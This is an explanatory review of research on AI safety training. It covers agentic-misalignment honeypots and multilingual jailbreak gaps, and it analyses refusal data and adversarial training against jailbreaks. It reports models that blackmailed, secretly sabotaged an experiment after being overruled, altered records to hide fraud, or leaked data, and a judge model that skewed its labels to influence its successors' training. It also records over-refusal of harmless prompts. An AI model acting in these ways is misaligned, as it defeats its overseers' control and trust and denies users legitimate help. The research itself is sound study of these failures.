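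Researchers considered three possible causes of the behaviour. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect. The safety training also might not have covered such situations, in which case the model would fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many science fiction stories about dangerous AI.

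The researchers concluded that gaps in the safety training data were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of this data was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat.

Two experiments support the idea that the model fell back on its original training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its safety training may have been tied to the Claude character rather than to the situation. The team also trained a base model, which had not yet had any safety training, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about well-behaved AI. This made misbehaviour in the test scenarios less common, even though the stories did not target those scenarios.

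To test the other two explanations, the team trained four versions of a smaller model further with reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens the better responses. Behaviour improved in all four, including a baseline with no special preparation. If Anthropic's safety training had been rewarding misbehaviour, behaviour should have worsened.

This is weaker evidence against a side effect of skill training. The reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, not the large amount of training on coding and other skills that could have caused such an effect. Hahm and colleagues found that skill training can weaken refusals in at least some models. Missing coverage is still the best-supported explanation for Claude 4, but skill training may have contributed.

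### Imitating the test or giving advice

The most obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the test. The test uses honeypots, situations that give the model a goal and a chance to reach it by unethical means. The team compared remedies on three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

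The team had Claude write and respond to tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not misbehave. Training on these 30 million tokens reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, although the scenarios were very close to the test.

The researchers then improved the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote them, for instance to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the new model trained only on the responses. The new responses were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored that option. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers increased the data to 85 million tokens.

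In another dataset, a user with an ethical problem asked for advice, and the model, which faced no temptation itself, gave a thoughtful answer. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much automatic defences should be allowed to do before a person approves. Three million tokens of these conversations had the same effect as the 85 million tokens of test-like data.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
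|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action with better reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action with better reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked partly because of a final step in which Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to match it more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. The responses to the test-like scenarios had the extra instructions but not this rewriting, so the comparison can't show how much the situation and the quality of the answers each contributed to the smaller dataset's success.

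The result still counts against the claim that only examples of the missing situation can repair a failure. The advice conversations had no tools, no working environment and no long series of actions, yet training on them nearly eliminated misbehaviour in scenarios that had all three. But a language model wrote both the advice conversations and the test-like data, and no one compared either dataset with expensive, realistic agent examples. Those might have worked better still, or prevented failures that the honeypots don't measure.

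Other training data that took little work to produce also helped. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a model trained on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI. The team also added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request, leaving the request itself unchanged. The tools were of no use for the request, and a human user was always present. When training included some of these modified tasks, the model improved faster on the honeypots, by a small but statistically significant amount. Because the team changed the tools and system prompts together, it is unclear how much the tools contributed. A lab could test this easily, since describing a tool takes far less effort than building a working one.

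### The danger of training on the test

Training a model on scenarios that resemble the test can lower its failure rate on the test but leave it prone to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic used the test-like scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

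In the experiments on Sonnet 4, too, training on test-like scenarios did not improve behaviour on a broader automated alignment assessment. The model trained on advice conversations misbehaved least on that assessment's overall measure.

The honeypots are useful because they indicate how a model might behave in other situations where it could gain from doing harm. Once a model has trained on close copies of them, a good score may show only that it has learned those situations. The developer then loses a warning sign while much of the underlying problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues think training on close copies of the test is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting round refusals, because the test then covers nearly the whole problem.

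This makes cheap test-like examples risky, largely regardless of how many there are. A lab can produce them quickly because it has already described the scenario, and they improve the score the lab is watching. To know whether they helped more widely, the lab needs a separate set of situations it never trains on, which is expensive to build for agents.

### The failures of summer 2026

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues point out that the tests cover only particular scenarios. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

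Two months later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), a search for new failures in 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and later Claude models. The researchers invented scenarios in which an agent could do harm, had another AI system simulate the people and tools, and reviewed the results by hand. They then ran three of the scenarios 20 times with each model they compared.

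In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on another model, but its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The Claude models never interfered secretly, but they often stopped or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. In another scenario, the founder of a failed company asks the agent to clean up files that reveal a suspicious payment to himself. In the third, an AI company publishes a misleading safety result and tells the agent to drop its objections.

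| Claude model | Stopped or changed the experiment openly | Altered records to hide the payment | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Some competitors did much worse in the fraud scenario. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19. By the 3/n rule, 0 failures in 20 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

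The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models until they found some. The resulting rates therefore don't estimate how often these failures happen in real use, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the models. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In related work that Lynch and colleagues cite, suppressing the internal signs of this recognition raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

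The case studies show that removing blackmail in the old scenarios did not make these models reliable in new ones. But the comparison includes no Claude model from before the change, so it can't show how far the benefits of the new training spread. A Claude 4 model might have done just as badly in these scenarios, or far worse.

In some of these failures, the model acted on its own ethical judgement. Training a model to reason about right and wrong could conceivably make it more willing to overrule the people in charge. Testing this would require running the same scenarios on two versions of one model, only one of which was trained on the advice conversations.

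The clearest example of such a failure involved no tools and only one step. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when the prompt said the correct one would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, and 3.3% of the time when the prompt reversed that consequence. Models from other companies made far fewer such errors, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

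A stricter definition of the labels cut the error rate of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model then often declined to give a label. Labs use AI judges to label large amounts of data cheaply. If a judge changes its labels to influence the next model, the lab ends up with incorrect training data, and checking the labels takes the human time that the judge was supposed to save.

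## What does refusal training miss in other languages, long conversations and rare crises?

Refusal data for chatbots leans towards short requests in English, but a user may write in Swahili, keep a conversation going for weeks or be in the middle of a psychotic episode. A good training example of any of these takes far more work to produce than a short English request.

### Languages with little data

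Researchers call a language low-resource if little digital text exists in it, even if many people speak it. Bengali usually counts as low-resource, though it has more than 200 million speakers.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it takes to produce good examples in Korean. The test has 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and state secrets, each with a harmful request, a similar harmless one and a list of grading questions. Native speakers needed 10 to 25 minutes to translate a task. Tasks that mentioned American agencies or places took 30 to 60 minutes, because the translators replaced these with Korean ones and translated the result back to check it. At those speeds, producing the whole test in one language would take roughly 430 to 900 hours of skilled work.

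Machine translation is much cheaper. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, machine-translated 100 English test prompts into five languages, tested a small model on them and had another model grade the answers, in about two hours on a laptop. Monitors also rely on machine translation. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the makers of two recent monitors report covering 17 and 119 languages, with data that relies substantially on machine-translated English. But a translated prompt still describes an American situation. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Llama 4 refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States and then planned one from China to Korea.

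Most safety research focuses on English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were exclusively in English. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages, even those with plenty of digital text. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that English still dominated every category of study, from tests to training methods.

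The best-known measurement of the resulting safety gap is now out of date. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Lee and colleagues recently tested 13 models on MultiJail, an older set of harmful prompts in ten languages, and compared the results in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese with those in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

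| Model | Unsafe answers in low-resource languages, compared with high-resource ones |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 points |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 points |
| Qwen3 | −1.5 points |

Across all 13 models, the unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. Llama 3.1, EXAONE and Mistral account for the whole difference, and the first two are small models from 2024. The same Llama model also had a gap in Gaikwad's tests, where it gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in the other languages (9.3%), although no native speaker checked the grading. The average gap on MultiJail has therefore nearly closed in most leading models, but the test is older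 than these models, so their developers may have trained on it or on similar prompts.

Some models are more cautious outside English. In Lee and colleagues' test, harm scores were about 10 points lower (out of 100) in Korean than in English. Part of this gap came from the elaborate wording the testers had added around the requests. Without it, the gap was small in closed models and reversed in open ones.

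An average gap near zero can also hide large inconsistencies. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages with 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health. The safety verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of the prompts. Some models gave unsafe answers, while others refused harmless questions. The 12.8% figure may make the inconsistency look worse than it is. If agreement means that all 12 languages get the same verdict, and each independently matches the usual verdict 84% of the time, all 12 will match for only about 12% of prompts (0.84^12).

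### Conversations that go on for weeks

Long conversations are slow to record and grade. The right answer to the last message may depend on something the user wrote a hundred messages earlier, so the grader has to read everything in between.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI gave no failure rates.

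OpenAI published a first figure two months later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, which OpenAI had selected because models were likely to fail in them.

Newer tests make that figure look less reassuring. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes tests in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. After an update, safe responses in long conversations rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, but because the rate of safe responses can't exceed 100%, the suicide and self-harm tests must have started at 67% or lower if the 50% is a relative increase, or at 50% or lower if it means percentage points. At least a third of the responses in those tests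 were therefore not the safe ones OpenAI wanted before the update. OpenAI built these tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but the 95% evidently did not hold for every kind of long conversation.

The update included more training and added a separate model that writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time if a serious safety concern comes up. In tests where the danger emerged over several conversations, safe responses rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not report how much of the improvement came from the notes and how much from the training.

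Such notes could make training examples much easier to produce, because a developer could pair a three-sentence summary with one new request instead of writing six weeks of conversation. The summaries have to be accurate, though. In OpenAI's evaluations, they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

OpenAI also tests its models on simulated long conversations about mental health. These are quick to produce but, like acted crises, may differ from real ones. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and outsiders can't work out from the relative gains it reports how often ChatGPT still fails.

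### Users in crisis

Conversations with people in a mental-health crisis are rare, potentially deadly and hard to judge without clinical training. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate of how common they are, along with results from automatic tests of its models' responses. The table shows how often answers from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and from the updated version met the company's standards in those tests.

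| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | August version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

By these estimates, about 7,000 of every ten million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 15,000 show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

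Even with an automatic filter, reviewers have to read many messages to find the few that show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all others (both rates are invented). A million messages contain about 100 real cases, so the filter would catch 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000 other messages. Reviewers would read over 100 flagged messages for each real case they found.

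Someone then has to decide what a good answer is. More than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in OpenAI's network contributed over several months by writing ideal responses, analysing and rating the models' answers, and advising on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones.

Even these experts often disagreed. When they judged whether a response was desirable, they reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose each clinician independently gives the correct verdict with probability p. Two of them agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

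p² + (1 − p)² = 0.74

which gives p ≈ 0.85. The majority verdict of three clinicians would then be right about 94% of the time, at three times the price. Clinicians with similar training may share the same mistakes, in which case a second and third opinion would add less than this.

The automatic scores may overstate the improvement, because OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. In the automatic test on psychosis and similar conditions, unsatisfactory answers fell from 73% with the August version to 8% with the new one, a cut of almost 90%. Clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers from the new version than from GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had already described GPT-4o as worse than the August version in mental-health emergencies. The comparison is rough, since the graders differed and the conversations may have too. But both kinds of test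 showed clear progress, and OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory responses in real use fell by 65% to 80%.

We can't attribute all of this to the clinicians' answers, because OpenAI also redirected sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis hotlines. To find out what the expensive examples contributed, OpenAI would have to train another version of the model without them.

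### Missing examples or weak ability?

A model may give unsafe answers in Yoruba because it understands the language poorly, in which case more refusal examples in Yoruba would do little good. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that training a language model on safety data translated into high-resource languages made its answers less harmful, but training on data translated into low-resource languages brought little or no improvement. This is direct evidence that simply buying the missing examples would not have solved the problem, at least for the models of that time.

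Poor command of a language can also make a model look safe. Gaikwad had to discard a set of prompts asking for copyrighted song lyrics because the model reproduced the lyrics in English but could not write fluent Yoruba, so it could hardly break the rule in that language. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) raises the same concern about tests that let the model write freely, where a garbled answer is easy to mistake for a safety result.

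Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the possible causes. They collected 1.9 million answers to MultiJail prompts from 61 configurations of models from five companies. Then they fitted a formula of the kind that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

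The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. A model's general safety is θ, and δ is how much that changes in a given language. The opposing terms are β, the difficulty of the prompt in English; γ, the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt; and τ, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in that language. A high γ could come from either poor language ability or a lack of safety examples, so the formula helps locate the failures but doesn't fully explain them.

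In 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the least safe language. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because only 2.2% of Grok's answers showed that it had misunderstood the prompt, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than 1%. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations had large effects. High values of τ were most common for physical harms such as theft and weapons. For current models, then, at least some of the gap is specific to certain subjects in certain languages, and training examples on those subjects are a plausible remedy.

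Research on models' internal states suggests that the two explanations overlap. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the patterns that mark harm in English, though the evidence is correlational. *Qwen-Scope* identified internal signals of toxic text in English and used them to detect it in other languages. Detection worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. It also worked better in the larger of two models. Greater language ability may therefore help English safety training transfer to other languages. That would fit the large gaps in the small Llama and EXAONE models, but not the one in Mistral Large 3, which is very large.

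For long conversations, no published test separates the two explanations. Kumar and colleagues' test with a Wikipedia page suggests that length alone is usually not enough, but an encyclopedia article is very different from weeks of intimate conversation.

GPT-5's score on psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 92% between two versions released about two months apart. The model could evidently handle most of these conversations once OpenAI had worked out how it should respond and trained it to do so. This makes weak ability the least convincing explanation for the crisis results.

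### Searching the model's internal states for gaps

A developer who wants to fill the gaps in refusal data has to find them first, and people tend to look for dangers they already know about. The Qwen team's method starts from what the model has learned. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal state into a few active "features" from a dictionary of about 65,000. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, which a language model can describe after reading texts that activate the feature.

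The team ran a sample of existing safety examples through Qwen3-8B and recorded which features activated at least once. They used a judge model to select the features relevant to safety, based on their descriptions. The first targets were the relevant features that none of these examples had activated.

For each target, a language model turned the description into a plain request, then rewrote the request to look more like a real attempt to get round a refusal. It paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. The team then ran every new request through Qwen3-8B and kept only those that activated the intended feature. It measured progress with a simple ratio:

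feature coverage = (relevant features that at least one example activates) / (all relevant features)

The new examples covered 99.74% of the features, while the same number of safety examples written without targets missed a substantial share. A feature counts as covered after a single example, and the ratio doesn't reflect how often the situation occurs in real use or how much harm it causes.

The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures and tested it on harmful and harmless requests.

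| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing + 4,000 new without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing + 4,000 new with targets | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Training the model on 8,000 targeted examples came close to the accuracy of training it on a set 15 times as large. But the whole gain over 8,000 existing examples came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more harmful requests succeeded.

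The test may not have been able to detect better refusals in rare situations, because its requests came from the same collection as the existing training examples. A fairer test would use harmful requests from the newly covered areas, written independently of the method. The search also can't find dangers the model doesn't represent, so it is less useful in languages the model handles poorly.

### Harmful prompts that the pipeline discards

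Gaps can also appear after a developer has thought of the right prompts. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) found one in a common way of making refusal data cheaply. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. A language model first wrote tens of thousands of harmful prompts. The researchers then gave each prompt to Qwen3-8B with an added instruction to refuse, and they kept the prompt and answer as a training example if a classifier judged the answer to be a refusal.

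The pipeline dropped 8,009 prompts, or 19.88% of the total. In nearly all these cases, the classifier found that the model had not refused despite being instructed to. These may be the prompts the model most needs training on, and someone who looks only at the finished dataset won't see that they are missing.

Suppose the model refuses a given prompt with probability q on each attempt. After r attempts, the chance that the prompt has made it into the training set is

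1 − (1 − q)^r

Suppose q, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.95 for some prompts and 0.2 for others. With one attempt per prompt, the pipeline keeps 95% of the first group and 20% of the second. With ten attempts, it keeps practically all of the first group and 89% of the second.

López-Ávila and colleagues retried the failed prompts several times with a stronger instruction to refuse, which left only 79 prompts, or 0.20%, without an accepted refusal. They also tried attaching a neutral refusal from another example to each failed prompt. Both repairs cost far less than a clinician's time. They did not rank the resulting models, so it is unclear how much the recovered prompts improved safety.

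Training on the data completed by retries raised the model's refusals of harmful political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training data was only about politics. Much of this apparent transfer may come from the model refusing more often in general, since it also refused 74% of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 2% before training.

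The researchers reduced this problem in a related model by adding about 5,000 harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. For example, one harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, while its harmful counterpart asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. On 1,539 new pairs, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, and refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%, so the model answered about 443 more harmless prompts and about 64 more harmful ones.

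## Does training against cheap attacks protect against costly ones?

Refusal training uses requests that someone has already thought of. Adversarial training adds a search for inputs that make the current model fail, and a thorough search costs far more than a quick one. Developers would save a lot of money if training a model on inputs found by quick searches also made it resist those found by thorough ones.

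### The search inside the training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single formula:

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss of a model with parameters θ. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S, such as a slight change to each pixel. In the inner maximum, the attacker picks the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep the average (E) of these worst-case losses low. If the worst-case loss is low for an input, no permitted change to that input will fool the model.

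In practice, attacks only approximate the inner maximum. A one-step attack calculates once how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss. A many-step attack takes smaller steps and repeats the calculation after each one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) explain in *Fast is better than free* that an N-step attack typically makes training N times slower. Storing old attacks doesn't avoid this slowdown, because the model keeps changing.

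Mądry and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network trained on seven-step attacks correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step attack. Networks trained on one-step attacks that were allowed to make large changes showed no resistance to many-step attacks.

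### How a model can defeat only the cheap attack

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin et al., 2017) explained this failure. A model can reach a low loss on one-step attacks by becoming robust, or because its loss bends so sharply around each image that a single calculation points the attack in a poor direction. In the second case, the attack produces weak changes, so the training loss falls while better attacks still succeed. The researchers compared this to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

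Their tests on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, show that training on one-step attacks weakened the attack more than it protected the classifier. For an ordinary classifier, one-step changes calculated on the classifier itself caused errors on 69.6% of images, and changes borrowed from another ordinary network caused errors on 43.8%. The first attack is tailored to the classifier, so it should work better than the borrowed one. But for a classifier trained on one-step attacks, the tailored attack caused errors on 26.6% of images and the borrowed one on 36.3%.

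Training a network against one-step attacks can suddenly stop protecting it against many-step attacks, which take more computation to produce. Wong and colleagues had named this collapse "catastrophic overfitting", and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) recorded it in a network trained on one-step attacks against CIFAR-10 images. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy against one-step attacks jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy against many-step attacks fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. A developer who tested only with one-step attacks would have seen the best result so far and missed the collapse.

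To find the cause, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the direction in which the loss rises fastest at an image with the direction in which it rises fastest at a random nearby point. A similarity of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are unrelated. During the collapse, the average similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05. They also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with only four filters, where a single filter caused it by amplifying fine noise. Switching that filter off raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71.

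### Repairing one-step training

Tramèr and colleagues added attacks calculated on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network in training can't weaken these attacks, because its parameters play no part in producing them. Training on them made the network more resistant to attacks calculated on networks it had not trained against.

Wong and colleagues found a simpler fix, which was to start each one-step attack from a random point near the image. With a suitable step size, this raised accuracy against a 50-step attack from 0% to 46.1% and took about 12 minutes of training. Training on seven-step attacks with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. One-step training therefore seemed to give most of the protection in less than a fifth of the time.

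But Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start helped mainly by making the changes smaller on average, and that the collapse returned when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 10 instead of 8. Their fix adds a penalty to the loss when the directions at an image and at a nearby point differ. The table shows accuracy against a 50-step attack.

| Training on | Changes of up to 8 | Changes of up to 16 |
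|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One-step attacks with a random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| One-step attacks with the penalty | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step attacks | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step attacks | 50.0% | 33.2% |

With the penalty, one-step training comes fairly close to ten-step training but takes about three times as long as plain one-step training. The random start had looked like a full repair only because the first tests used small changes. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that a later noise-based repair also collapses when the permitted changes are large enough. On ImageNet, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with changes of up to 2 or 4.

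An attack that takes too much compute to train on can still help a developer decide when to stop training. Wong and colleagues ran the many-step attack on a small batch of images during training and stopped when accuracy against it suddenly fell. Stopping early left the network with 38.9% accuracy against the strong attack instead of 0%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.1% instead of 85.2%.

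### Changing numbers instead of words

An attack on a language model that uses real text has to try many combinations of words, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided this search by changing the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. These numbers can change gradually, so the methods developed for images work on them too. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real word, so a user couldn't type them.

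The earlier method needed 2,570 passes through the model to find one attack in real text, while an attack on the embeddings needed 20. Over a whole training run, the text method needed at least 299 times as much computing. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still describes the search over text as requiring a lot of computing.

Training on these artificial inputs protected models against attacks written in real text. In Zephyr-7B, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 10% of the time after embedding training and 40% of the time after training on text attacks found by search. Further training without attacks brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the attacks. The rewriting attack still often succeeded against two of the other models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini.

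Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a model against one-step attacks on the embeddings. It was about as robust as one trained on ten-step attacks and only slightly less useful, so the collapse seen in image classifiers did not recur in this test.

Some theory helps explain why training against attacks that are easier to produce can transfer in this way. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified model that learns from examples in its input, and links robustness to changes in the embeddings with robustness to changes in the input itself. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and practical evidence that training on attacks that add a short text can protect against attacks that add a quadratically longer one. Ignoring constants, training on 20 added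 tokens would help against about 400. This evidence concerns longer versions of one kind of attack and gives no reason to expect protection against a different kind.

### Combining two cheap methods

*MixAT* (2025) tested the same defences more severely. It counts a harmful request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds, because a determined attacker can try them all. By this measure, embedding training left Zephyr-7B vulnerable on 67.5% of requests.

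The paper's own method has a language model reword each harmful request, which costs less than a dollar per training run, and then attacks the embeddings of the reworded version. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests, and the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model still answered.

| Training on | Estimated cost | Requests on which an attack succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
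|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Searched text | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Attacks on embeddings | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Reworded requests | $9 | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewording and embeddings combined | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| The combination plus some searched text | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Each cheap method did badly alone, but the combination did far better than the expensive search. Adding searched text to the combination reduced failures by a further three requests out of 40, at more than seven times the cost. Two other models showed similar reductions of 10 percentage points. The model also answered fewer harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from refusing more often.

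For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the version with searched text cost $243. The paper found that costs grew roughly in proportion to model size. If that trend held up to a trillion parameters, the same run would cost about $17,000. A trillion parameters is far beyond the tested range, but the estimate suggests that a large lab could afford some searched text if it judged the extra protection worthwhile.

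When the researchers prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, failures roughly doubled. In Llama 3 8B, for example, they rose from 25% to 52.5%. A developer therefore can't prepare a set of attacks once and reuse it without losing protection.

### Poor coverage and weak search

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a different kind of failure in both their models and the one trained on searched text. Most of the harmful training requests were commands, and the models had learned to react to that style. The model trained on searched text refused "Tell me a story" but answered some harmful requests that were phrased differently. A stronger search around each command would not have helped much, because the missing examples were in a different style.

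Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate these two sources of error. Let R_real be the average worst-case loss over the prompts that lead to harmful responses in real language, R_train the same average over the training set, and R_found the average loss of the attacks that the search actually finds. In symbols, their split is:

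R_real − R_found = (R_real − R_train) + (R_train − R_found)

The first bracket is the coverage error, which comes from prompts that the training set doesn't represent. The reaction to commands was an error of this kind. The second bracket is the search error, which comes from failing to find the worst change to a prompt in the set. The collapse of the image classifiers was a search error, since the one-step attack found almost no loss where a many-step attack found a lot.

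Hu and colleagues argue that earlier adversarial training for language models reduced the search error but neglected coverage. They say this is why models that resist elaborate attacks still fail on simple rewordings and translations. The claim is too strong for *MixAT*, which also extends coverage by using 40 strategies to reword prompts. It fits pure embedding training much better, because that method stays close to the developer's original prompts.

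### Generating prompts from the answers

Hu and colleagues needed many different prompts for each kind of harm to improve coverage. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is good at producing a response to a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so the researchers could give it a harmful response and have it fill in prompts that might have led to it.

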